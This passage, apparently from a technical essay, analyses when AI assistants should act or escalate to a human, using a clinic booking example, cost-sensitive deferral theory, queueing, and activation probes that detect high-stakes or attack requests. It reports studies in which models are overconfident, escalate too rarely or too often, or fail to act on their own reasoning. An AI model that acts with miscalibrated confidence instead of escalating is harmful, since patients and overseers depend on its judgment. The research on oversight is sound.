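Calibration matters most when the stakes are high. If an error costs 100 times as much as escalating, a model should act only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. A model whose confidence is always 5 points too high will also act when its real chance of being right is only 94%, where the expected cost of acting is 6 times the cost of escalating. If an error costs only 4 times as much as escalating, the threshold is 75%. The same bias then lets the model act at 70%, where the expected cost of acting is only 1.2 times the cost of escalating.

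DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the confidence of eight language models from how often they escalated in tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals and film preferences. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and a real accuracy of 78%, but its implied accuracy in individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

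*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A clinic could do this by setting a stricter threshold for messages that mention symptoms, but it would still have trouble checking whether its model is well calibrated near 99% confidence. If the model reports 99% confidence but is right only 97% of the time, about a fifth of 100-message samples will contain at most one error, making the model look well calibrated.

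Selective prediction does not rely on this premise, because it sets its threshold by counting errors on labelled data. The model only has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Within a given case, ChatGPT Health was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so no threshold on its stated confidence would have helped there.

Franc and colleagues note that the cost of declining is hard to set when it and the cost of an error have different units. The clinic would have to express the harm of delayed heart attack treatment in minutes of a nurse's time. For a message with a 0.5% chance of danger, the assistant should act if an error costs 100 times as much as escalating, but escalate if an error costs 500 times as much. A clinic that can't decide between these ratios needs a different kind of rule.

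Learning to defer usually requires the expert's answer to every training example. The clinic's nurse, and any other expert the system could defer to, would have to assess thousands of old messages, most of them routine. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduced the number of expert answers to below 40% of the usual amount without losing accuracy, by asking experts mainly about examples where the remaining candidate rules disagreed. The method still needs the correct answer to every example.

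A deferral rule also needs more than an overall accuracy figure. The Californian triage nurses under-triaged only 3.3% of all visits but missed about a third of the critically ill patients. A rule based on the first figure would rely too much on escalation for the patients who need it most. The nurse's performance also depends on the rule, because more escalations can cause alarm fatigue. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary, but most of the basic theory treats the expert as fixed.

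Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds only if future tasks come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. Suppose the phrase "a bit out of breath" meant a 0.1% chance of danger in the clinic's old messages. At a cost ratio of 500, the cut-off is 0.2%, so the assistant should act. If the clinic then takes on a group of heart patients, for whom the same phrase means a 1% chance of danger, the assistant should escalate. But a model trained on the old messages would still act, because the text is the same.

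*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to make a prediction. *Ambiguity rejection* covers inputs that could plausibly belong to more than one class, and *novelty rejection* covers inputs unlike the training data. A confidence threshold deals mainly with ambiguity. A model can assign high confidence to a kind of message that was absent from its training data, so the clinic would need a separate check for novelty. That check wouldn't catch the heart patients, because their messages resemble the training data.

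All three methods decide once per task whether to act or escalate, using the information available at that moment. This works when the stakes go unnoticed, but it leaves out the questions, later checks and limits on the assistant that the other three cases call for. Shaikh instead lets a model reconsider the decision at every step of its work.

### Why error rates ignore stakes

A rule that minimises the error rate treats a wrong film suggestion and a missed heart attack alike, because each counts as one error. Suppose a router handles both film suggestions and patient messages, and a reviewer has time for one more task. The model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a film and a 1% chance of being wrong that a message is routine. The error-minimising rule sends the film to the reviewer, because that removes 0.3 expected errors rather than 0.01.

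Suppose that a wrong film costs a tenth as much as an escalation and a missed heart attack costs 500 times as much. The expected harm is then 0.03 escalations for the film and 5 for the message, so the reviewer should read the message. The threshold rule gives this result if each task has its own cost ratio. For the film, the threshold is 1 − 10, which is below zero, so the model should never escalate it.

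The deferral loss can also account for stakes through *c*(*x*, *y*). If a designer sets *c* low for patient messages and high for films, the trained system will defer more of the messages. This works when the stakes are visible in the type of task, but not when serious and routine tasks look the same, because a wrong answer from the model always has a loss of 1, whatever harm it does.

Suppose a message has a 1% chance of being an emergency, and the cost *c* of the nurse's time is 0.5 for a routine message and 0 for an emergency. If the assistant keeps the message, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, where 1 is the loss from keeping an emergency. If it defers to the nurse, the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. The assistant therefore keeps the message, and lowering *c* for emergencies cannot change this because it is already zero.

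Mozannar and Sontag solve this with a more general loss that gives the model's errors their own cost, and they provide a consistent surrogate for it. If a missed emergency costs 250, which is 500 times the nurse's cost of 0.5, keeping the message has an expected loss of 2.5. That is more than the nurse's cost, so the system defers. Counting every emergency in the training data 250 times would have the same effect.

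Learning such a rule is difficult because someone has to supply the costs for every training example. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a set of 10,000 old messages contains about ten high-stakes ones, and the clinic would have to find them and decide how bad it would have been to miss each one. The clinic's log records the message about chest tightness as a completed booking. If that record becomes the training label, the system learns that moving the appointment was correct and had zero cost.

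## Deferral rules when the costs are uncertain

The threshold rule requires a single figure for the cost of a wrong action, which the clinic can't get from its log of completed bookings. The clinic can instead treat the cost as a random quantity, *C*, which is small for most messages and very large for a few. Let *W* be 1 if the assistant handles a message wrongly and 0 otherwise. The assistant should escalate when the expected value of *C* × *W*, given what it can see of the message, exceeds the cost of escalating.

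It is tempting to multiply the average cost of an error by the probability of one. The result is off by a term that statisticians call the *covariance*:

expected value of (*C* × *W*) = average *C* × average *W* + covariance of *C* and *W*

The covariance between error rate and stakes is large when the model errs most often on high-stakes messages. It is zero if the error rate is the same for low-stakes and high-stakes messages, and negative if the model is most reliable on the high-stakes ones.

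### Errors that fall on the expensive messages

Suppose 1,000 messages look alike to the router, and the nurse never makes a mistake. The costs here are invented and measured in escalations, so sending a message to the nurse costs 1:

| Messages | Number | Cost of an error | Error rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 990 | 1 | 2% | 19.8 |
| Critical | 10 | 1,000 | 60% | 6,000 |

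The expected loss from automating all 1,000 messages is 6,019.8, or about 6.02 per message. This is above the threshold of 1, so the clinic should escalate them all. Multiplying the average cost of an error (10.99) by the average error rate (2.58%) gives a loss of only about 0.28 per message, which would lead the clinic to automate them all. That estimate is 5.74 too low because it omits the covariance between error cost and error rate.

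Of the roughly 26 expected errors, only 6 fall on critical messages, but those 6 cause 99.7% of the loss. An accuracy check would still show that the assistant is right 97% of the time. Costs and errors don't have to be closely correlated for their covariance to be large. Their correlation here is only 0.36, but the covariance is large because the costs vary so much.

A clinic has reason to expect a positive covariance. Critical messages are rare, so a model has few to learn from, and the fact that makes a message critical is often missing from the text. But the covariance can be negative, since some emergencies are easy to recognise, as ChatGPT Health's results on the four textbook cases showed. If the assistant were wrong on 2.6% of routine messages and 0.5% of critical ones, multiplying the averages would still give 0.28, but the true loss would be 0.08. The clinic therefore needs to know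 the error rate on critical messages separately.

That rate is hard to measure. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001) points out that costs and probabilities are generally not independent, and that the examples with known costs are not representative of the rest. At the clinic, the examples with known costs would mostly be messages that looked suspicious enough for the nurse to open. The report corrects for this with a method, based on the economist James Heckman's work, that models how examples enter the sample. Such a correction can help only if the clinic knows something about why some messages reached the nurse and others did not.

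### What a question is worth

The covariance arises only among messages that the router can't tell apart. In the example, all errors on routine messages cost the same, as do all errors on critical messages, so the covariance within each group is zero. Suppose a question costs 0.2 per message, including the patient's time, and the answer separates the two groups perfectly. Asking it for all 1,000 messages costs 200, escalating the 10 critical messages costs 10, and automating the other 990 costs 19.8 in expected errors. The total is 229.8, or about 0.23 per message, compared with 1 per message for escalating everything. The question would be worth asking at any cost up to 0.97 per message.

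Real questions are weaker. Let *m* be the share of critical messages that the question misses and *f* the share of routine messages that it wrongly flags. A missed critical message costs 600 on average (60% of 1,000) instead of 1, and a flagged routine message costs 1 instead of 0.02. The loss per message becomes

0.23 + 5.99 × *m* + 0.97 × *f*.

Asking the question is worthwhile if it raises no false alarms and misses less than about 13% of critical messages, or if it misses none and flags up to 79% of routine ones.

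Dutch out-of-hours clinics already ask questions of this kind. When someone calls about chest pain, a triage assistant checks the caller's general condition and works through seven questions about the pain. Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, followed 280 of these callers for at least six weeks. The protocol had marked 35 of the 36 who had a major event, such as a heart attack, as urgent, but also about 80% of those who had none. *Evaluation of telephone triage among chest pain patients in out-of-hours primary care*, an earlier study of 1,803 callers, found more misses and fewer false alarms. With these error rates in the worked example, asking costs more than escalating everything:

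| Question | Critical messages missed | Routine messages flagged | Loss per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Misses a few | 5% | 0% | 0.53 |
| Break-even on misses | 12.9% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Break-even on false alarms | 0% | 79.4% | 1.00 |
| Dutch protocol, Manten and colleagues | 2.8% | 80.3% | 1.18 |
| Dutch protocol, earlier study | 17.0% | 57.6% | 1.81 |

The protocol's errors were mainly false alarms in the newer study and mainly misses in the earlier one. This is a hard test because every caller had chest pain. Most people who want to move an appointment don't have chest pain, so a question about symptoms would probably identify a far larger share of them as non-urgent.

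Some patients will not answer, so the clinic has to decide how to handle them. Suppose 5% of routine patients and 20% of critical ones don't reply, perhaps because they are too unwell. If the assistant treats silent patients as routine, the loss is 1.43 per message, which is worse than escalating everything. Escalating every silent patient reduces the loss to 0.28.

Incomplete answers are common even when patients have time. In *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 stable chest-pain patients in a Stockholm emergency department an automated questionnaire on a tablet, and could calculate risk scores for 838. The questionnaire took a median of 23 minutes to collect enough data for one of the scores, and the study excluded people who could not read Swedish or felt too tired. Fewer people would run out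 of time with a booking assistant that asks one question, but it would also collect less information.

The value of an answer also depends on who uses it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) studies systems that choose a handler and an extra source of information together, because the same source may correct one handler's mistake but add little for another. For example, a list of the patient's medicines might change a pharmacist's decision but not the booking assistant's.

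### When people dispute the costs

So far the clinic has known that a critical error costs 1,000. If its managers disagree about this figure, they can first check whether the disagreement would change their decision. Automating everything costs more than escalating everything whenever a critical error costs more than about 163. Between these two options, a manager who estimates 200 and one who estimates 5,000 would therefore both choose to escalate everything.

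*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) examines how the assumed cost of an error changes the best confidence threshold for robots that can hand a decision to a fallback. As that cost rises from half the cost of deferring to 20 times as much, the best threshold moves from accepting every prediction to deferring heavily. The method doesn't estimate the costs, so the user has to supply them.

When the disagreement does change the decision, the clinic can use a *worst-case rule*, which picks the policy with the smallest loss under the least favourable plausible costs. *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (2026) describes how to use data to build a set of plausible costs that contains the true cost with a chosen probability. The amount the clinic can lose by acting cautiously is then limited, and the limit rises as the set gets wider. The method relies on costs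 that someone eventually observes, so it can't settle a disagreement about how many hours of a nurse's time a heart attack is worth.

Suppose the clinic's managers put the cost of a critical error somewhere between 100 and 4,000, and the question misses 5% of critical messages and raises no false alarms:

| Policy | Loss if a critical error costs 100 | Loss if it costs 4,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
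| Automate everything | 0.62 | 24.02 | 23.02 |
| Ask, then escalate the critical messages found | 0.26 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| Escalate everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The worst-case rule escalates everything, because 1.00 is less than 1.43. The objection is that it will nearly always do so, since almost any message has some tiny chance of being critical, and a high enough upper figure then makes escalation the safest choice. One alarmed manager who supplies such a figure could set the policy for the whole clinic.

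The last column gives a milder rule. *Regret* is how much more a policy costs than the best policy available at the true cost. Choosing the smallest maximum regret favours asking here, because escalating everything has a regret of 0.74 per message if the cost of critical errors turns out to be low. But if the upper figure rises above about 5,000, this rule escalates everything too. Both calculations have a deeper fault, because they vary the cost of an error but fix the cost of an escalation at 1. If the nurse receives every message, the critical ones wait behind the rest, and the worst case should include that delay.

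### Ceilings on missed cases

A clinic can set a limit on missed cases and choose the cheapest policy that stays below it, which avoids having to put a price on a missed case. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a version of this for AI agents in companies, choosing the oversight policy that meets a reliability target at the lowest expected operating cost. It measures the people and the AI together.

Doctors already think in terms of a maximum miss rate. Most emergency doctors accept missing fewer than 1% of serious heart cases, according to *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey, and GPs would like to get close to that. In the study by Brandberg and colleagues, two of the four risk scores met this limit, with 4 missed cases among 416 patients rated low-risk and 2 among 286. One more missed case would have put either score over the limit.

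These percentages are shares of the patients whom the doctors or scores judged safe. When critical messages are rare, a ceiling on that kind of share is as easy to meet as a 1% error target. The clinic should instead limit the share of critical messages that it misses, and use labelled samples to check that the rule stays within that limit.

Like an error target, a ceiling still implies how bad one outcome is relative to another. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites an analysis that would accept a 2% miss rate, because further tests can also harm patients. Someone who stops testing at a 2% risk treats a missed case as 50 times as bad as the tests, and stopping at 1% raises that to 100 times. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) made a similar conversion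 for bank fraud. They calculated that a target of catching as much fraud as possible while rejecting 5% of honest applicants implies that a missed fraud is about 17.5 times as bad as a wrongly rejected applicant.

A limit on missed cases and a limit on unnecessary escalations may be impossible to meet together. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* reports that most of about 300 GPs would accept missing 0.5–2.5% of cases, with at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each real one. A simplified version of one risk score could not meet both limits, because one threshold sent too many people to hospital and the next barely reduced the number of missed cases. In the worked example, the newer figures for the Dutch protocol would mean about 82 unnecessary escalations for each critical message found.

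In *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, Maloof suggests plotting the whole trade-off between detection and false alarms when the costs are unknown. He found that resampling the data, moving the threshold and changing the assumed costs all produced classifiers on the same curve. People who disagree about the costs are therefore disagreeing about which point on the curve to use. To get a better curve, the clinic needs better information, such as the answer to a question.

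### How a full queue changes the threshold

An escalation is more of a burden when the nurse has 200 unread messages than when the inbox is empty. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states that, at minimum, escalations must arrive more slowly than reviewers can deal with them, or the queue grows without limit.

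Waits become long well before that point. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the nurse's time in use, and *v* measures how much review times vary. If a review takes 5 minutes on average and *v* is 1, the waits are:

| Share of the nurse's time in use | Average wait | Total waiting added by one more escalation |
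|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 8 hours 15 minutes |

The last column, calculated from the same formula, includes the delay to everyone else in the queue. At 90%, the average wait is more than four times the ten minutes that ACEM allows for likely cardiac chest pain. A few long reviews among many short ones raise *v* and lengthen the waits, even if the average review time stays the same.

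The threshold should therefore rise with the load. At a cost ratio of 500, for example, it goes from a 0.2% chance of danger to 0.6% if congestion triples the cost of an escalation.

Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who checks an AI system's drafts. In their model, the reviewer should check a draft when its chance of containing an error exceeds θ/(κ*K*), where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time at the current load, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and *K* is the cost of an error that gets through. When risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens and the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, so the reviewer lets through drafts that would previously have been checked.

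These figures come from chosen parameters, and the model treats every error as equally harmful. The formula gives more reassuring results when some errors are treated as worse than others. An error that is 100 times as harmful has a threshold 100 times lower, or about 0.33% even under the heavier load. A busy clinic should therefore stop escalating doubtful questions about parking long before it stops escalating those about chest pain.

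*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* also proposes loosening the permitted error rate whenever reviews would exceed capacity. This keeps the queue stable, but it permits more missed emergencies whenever the clinic is short of staff. A fallback that doesn't need the nurse, such as telling the patient to ring 999, would be better for urgent messages.

### Dividing work among a limited team

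Alves and colleagues assign a whole batch of cases at once, because a deferral rule that considers one case at a time would send every case to the best expert, however long that expert's queue. They train one model to classify cases and another to predict how likely each expert is to be right about a case, using past cases each judged by only one expert. A solver then finds the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions, weighted by cost, within each expert's workload limit.

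The test of the method used fraud alerts from a synthetic set of a million bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts and a classifier. Averaged over six scenarios with different alert rates and cost ratios, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. In one scenario with the middle cost ratio, its errors cost the equivalent of 3.4 missed frauds per 100 alerts, compared with 3.6 for an earlier method that tried the best analyst first and moved to the next best when that analyst was full, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.6 for the classifier alone. In the scenario with fewer alerts and the cheapest false alarms, the method did no better than random assignment.

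The gains are modest, and real analysts may be harder to predict than simulated ones. The method also assumes the cost ratio is known. Cases must wait for a batch to fill, so the method is better suited to a day's fraud alerts than to an urgent message about chest tightness.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, handle tasks one by one as the queue changes. A language model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The system then either accepts the answer or sends the question to an expert who is always right. It should defer when the model's accuracy at that level of confidence is below

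1 − *M*(*b*)/*c_e*,

where *c_e* is the cost of a wrong answer and *M*(*b*) is the full cost of adding a question to a queue of *b*, including later delays. The threshold falls as the queue grows. In their main tests a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. Without congestion the threshold would be 75%, but the expert could handle only about 35% of the questions, so it never exceeds about 69% even when the queue is empty.

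The model's accuracy is unknown at the start, and the system receives the right answer only for questions it defers. If a few early results make the model look more accurate than it is, the system stops deferring and receives no further answers that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back.

The experiments tested two small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, for 100,000 questions each. Trusting the agreement score worked fairly well on the mathematics problems. On the medical questions, the larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed, and trusting the score led to 20 to 65 times as much regret as the best cautious method. Methods that ignored the queue also generally did much worse when the expert was slow.

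Two of the assumptions are dangerous for the clinic. The first is that every wrong answer costs the same, so the rule depends only on accuracy and omits the covariance of *C* and *W*. Replacing the expected cost of a wrong answer with the expected value of *C* × *W* would fix this. The second is that the queue holds at most eight questions, and when it is full the system has to accept the model's answer, even to an urgent question. A clinic would need to reserve some places for urgent messages.

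### Consulting an expert without adopting the answer

The methods above hand the decision to the expert. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) instead let a system buy an expert's answer and correct it before use. Their example is a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecast may be worth the fee only if the system subtracts the usual error.

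One system makes its own prediction and then decides whether to pay for one expert's answer. Before seeing that answer, it sets a rule for correcting its prediction based on how far the expert disagrees with it. It learns this rule from the answers it has already bought. Early corrections are poor, so a useful expert can seem not worth paying for at first. To compensate, the system rates experts more favorably while it is still uncertain about them.

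On one synthetic and three weather data sets, the system's total cost of errors and fees was 2–7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. When the researchers raised the fee 50-fold on one of the weather sets, the system went from consulting an expert on 96% of predictions to 0.1%. A clinic faces the same choice when its nurse is busy, because a queue acts like a higher fee.

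The "experts" here were simulated sensors and other forecasting models, and the system learned the true outcome after every prediction. A clinic may not learn what happened to a patient for months, if ever. It could reasonably use this approach to correct a nurse's estimates of appointment lengths, because it learns the actual lengths the same day. But it would have far too few outcomes to learn when to overrule a nurse who says a patient should go to hospital.

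## Training models to detect high stakes and to escalate

All of these rules need an estimate, based on a message's text, of how likely the message is to be dangerous. The clinic could add a detector that reads every message and alerts the nurse, whatever the booking assistant is doing. Or it could train the assistant to decide when to act and when to escalate. A detector is easier to test, and the clinic can adjust its threshold without changing the assistant, but only the assistant can ask the patient a question and use the answer.

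### Keyword rules

The simplest detector is a list of words. A rule that escalates any message containing "chest" would have caught the message about chest tightness. It takes almost no compute to run, and the nurse can see at once why it escalated each message. But it would also flag every question about a chest X-ray appointment, and miss a patient who writes that it feels as if someone is sitting on them.

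A classifier can learn from examples how much weight to give each word. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) compares such a classifier with DistilBERT, a small language model, on emergency complaints that GPT-4 wrote in the style of patients. The word-based classifier caught 87% of the urgent complaints and DistilBERT caught 59%, although DistilBERT was right more often overall (96% against 81%). The comparison does not hold the false positive rate fixed, so the two may differ only in how they trade misses against false alarms. A clinic considering a more elaborate detector should compare it with a word list at the same number of false alarms.

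Keywords can also be one input among several. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that uses such signals only to propose a handoff to a person. A fixed rule about the state of the conversation determines whether the handoff happens.

### A probe that reads the model's internal states

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses a language model's internal states rather than reading the text directly. When the model processes a message, each layer represents every token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input.

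The probes take as input Llama-3.3-70B's internal state at layer 31 of 80, which consists of 8,192 numbers per token. The main design has two sets of 8,192 weights, one to score how strongly each token suggests high stakes and the other to determine how much each token counts. The probe converts the weighted average of the token scores into a final score between 0 and 1. Llama computes its internal states anyway when it processes the message, so the probe needs only about a millionth of the compute that a second language model would use to read it.

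*Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that runs probes on live models and can stop a reply while the model is still processing the request. At the clinic, it could stop the reply before the assistant offers Thursday at 10:20. The clinic's supplier would probably have to set this up, because a company that uses a model over the internet usually cannot see its internal states.

To train the probe, McKenzie's team had GPT-4o write about 8,000 messages in three steps:

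1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations on the same topic, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and another teacher finds that pupils have lost interest in composting.
2. For each pair it wrote two messages that someone in those situations might send, with the same tone, language and approximate length.
3. It scored each message from 1 to 10 for stakes and for its own confidence. The researchers dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8.

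The researchers added the intermediate step of writing situations because GPT-4o's first attempts relied too much on telltale words. They also removed messages dominated by words such as "minor", but a classifier that only counted words could still sort 88.9% of the training data correctly. A similar classifier did much worse than the probe on outside data, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

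The outside data came from six existing collections, which GPT-4o labelled in the same way:

| Test set | Contents | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, including harmful requests | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful answers | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 |
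| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

The main measure is *AUROC*, the area under the curve of sensitivity against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random high-stakes example scores higher than a random low-stakes one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The probe's average AUROC across the six sets was 0.916, and probes on two smaller models reached 0.887 and 0.913. This performance was comparable to that of medium-sized language models that read the text and judged the stakes, though the largest such models did better.

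AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a clinic has to choose one. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes examples and the best language model detected 55%.

### From balanced tests to rare emergencies

Half the examples in each test set were high-stakes. If the clinic's suppliers handled a million messages, of which 1 in 1,000 was critical, the same rates would give:

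| Detector | Critical messages caught | Critical messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 430 | 570 | 9,990 |
| Best language model | 550 | 450 | 9,990 |

Nurses would open about 24 messages for each critical one the probe found, which is tolerable, but most critical messages would never reach them. McKenzie and colleagues say neither kind of detector could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest accepting a false positive rate of 20–40% and having something else check the flagged messages. In the example, that would mean checking roughly 200,000 to 400,000 routine messages.

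Real messages would probably be harder than the test, too, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases from both the training data and the test sets. This filter could easily drop the message about chest tightness. Even on the remaining examples, two team members who labelled them by hand agreed on "high" or "low" only 78% of the time. They agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time, which suggests that its labels are a reasonable summary of human opinion. But the labels record how serious a text sounds to GPT-4o, and nobody checked what happened to the person who wrote it.

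Some of the probe's errors look a lot like the clinic's. It gave a harmful request a lower score when it followed a harmless one about planning a trip to Barcelona. A message that mentions a symptom after asking to move an appointment has the same structure. The probe also wrongly flagged someone who had used emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, because of the word "emergency". It raised false alarms on very short social media posts such as "What's the schedule?", and a booking service receives many messages that short.

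The probe also missed many cases in ToolACE, where the stakes can depend on facts outside the text. For example, looking up a share price is routine for most people but high-stakes for a company that trades on the answer.

Training the probe on 32 added examples from the setting where it would be used improved its results, and with more examples it outperformed the best language model given only instructions. But half of the 32 were high-stakes. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the clinic would have to read about 16,000 randomly sampled messages to find 16 critical ones.

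### Choosing which messages get a second look

McKenzie's team also tested a two-stage detector, in which a probe scores every message and a language model scores only the uncertain ones. They ranked the messages by the probe's score, sent the language model a chosen percentage closest to the median, and averaged the two scores for those messages. The combination matched one 8-billion-parameter model's usual accuracy while sending it only 40% of the messages. With most of the language models they tried, the combination beat either detector alone.

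The median is a sensible place to look when half the messages are high-stakes, because it falls between the two groups. At 1 in 1,000, the median message is an ordinary booking request. To see how much this matters, assume that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and set the curves far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.916. If the second stage can read 100,000 of the million messages, the choice of messages makes a large difference:

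| Messages sent to the second stage | Critical messages among them |
|---|---|
| 10% closest to the median | About 15 of 1,000 |
| 10% with the highest scores | About 750 of 1,000 |

The researchers write that they would not recommend the median rule in deployment, where a flag is meant to trigger further checks.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a better version, which Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Requests that score below a lower threshold pass, those above an upper threshold are flagged, and a language model reads those in between. The researchers tune both thresholds on labelled data, so the uncertain band can lie anywhere in the ranking. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either detector alone, although the error bars were wide.

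To set a single detector's threshold, they minimise a weighted sum of error rates, giving the false alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate because real attacks are rare. The right weight depends on the base rate and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a weight of ten treats one miss as about as bad as 100 false alarms. At the same base rate, a clinic that considers one miss as bad as 500 false alarms should give the false alarm rate only about twice the weight of the miss rate.

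The Gemini work also shows that a probe can miss a danger sign in a long text. A simple probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, while one that used the highest score from any short stretch missed 3%. Patients' messages are far shorter, but an assistant that reads a whole conversation or medical record along with the message could have the same problem.

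### Detection and action in the same model

A probe can detect a hazard that the model does not flag in its reply. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard. A probe on the model's internal states separated the hazardous messages from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. The model's replies flagged only 45% of the hazards, or 73% under a better method of interpreting the replies.

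The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. A probe that had learned only to recognise the doctor's writing would have an AUROC of 0.83. The figures also compare an AUROC with a detection rate, which are different measures. Treating the original replies as yes-or-no scores gives them an AUROC of about 0.65, which is a fairer comparison with 0.98.

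Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, avoided the problem of different writers by using the 60 triage cases based on the ChatGPT Health test. In three small open models, a probe on the internal states over the case description could detect whether the case was an emergency, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. Just before the model answered, the AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.88 in two of the models and to chance in the third. The sample is small, and the probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the signal. Still, both studies suggest that a detector should read the model's states while it processes the message rather than wait for its answer.

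Sending the probe's alerts to a person, as Basu's team suggests, seems more promising than using its signal to correct the reply. The team tried several ways of altering the model's internal states. With the best one, the model caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had previously missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had previously caught.

Larger models also sometimes fail to act on their own reasoning. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that on 3.1–9.1% of questions about cancer care, a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision did not follow it. The most cautious models did this most often. The proposed remedy is to train models with rewards that reflect the expected consequences of each decision.

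### Models that decide whether to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models decide whether to escalate. Each model first received a case, such as a loan application, along with an accuracy signal. For example, it might be told that a simple rule based on the applicant's credit score was right for 91% of similar applications. The model made a prediction and gave its reason in one sentence. It then saw its own prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a person.

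By varying the accuracy in the signal, the researchers could estimate the point at which each model escalated half the time. This is the model's implied threshold. The last column works backwards from the threshold formula to the cost ratio at which that threshold would be right:

| Model | Implied threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
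| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means that the model would escalate more than half the time even if the signal indicated perfect accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Nobody told the models how bad an error would be in these tests, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But a clinic that installed GPT-5-mini without instructions would have an assistant that acts as if a wrong action were only twice as bad as calling the nurse. Without an accuracy signal, an overconfident model would escalate even less often than its threshold suggests.

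The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%. They also gave the models more room to reason. The figures are the share of cases in which the model made the cheaper choice:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
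| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The low figures in the first and third rows are unsurprising because the models were scored against a cost ratio they had not seen. The second row is more informative and shows that stating the cost ratio hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B until the model could also reason about it.

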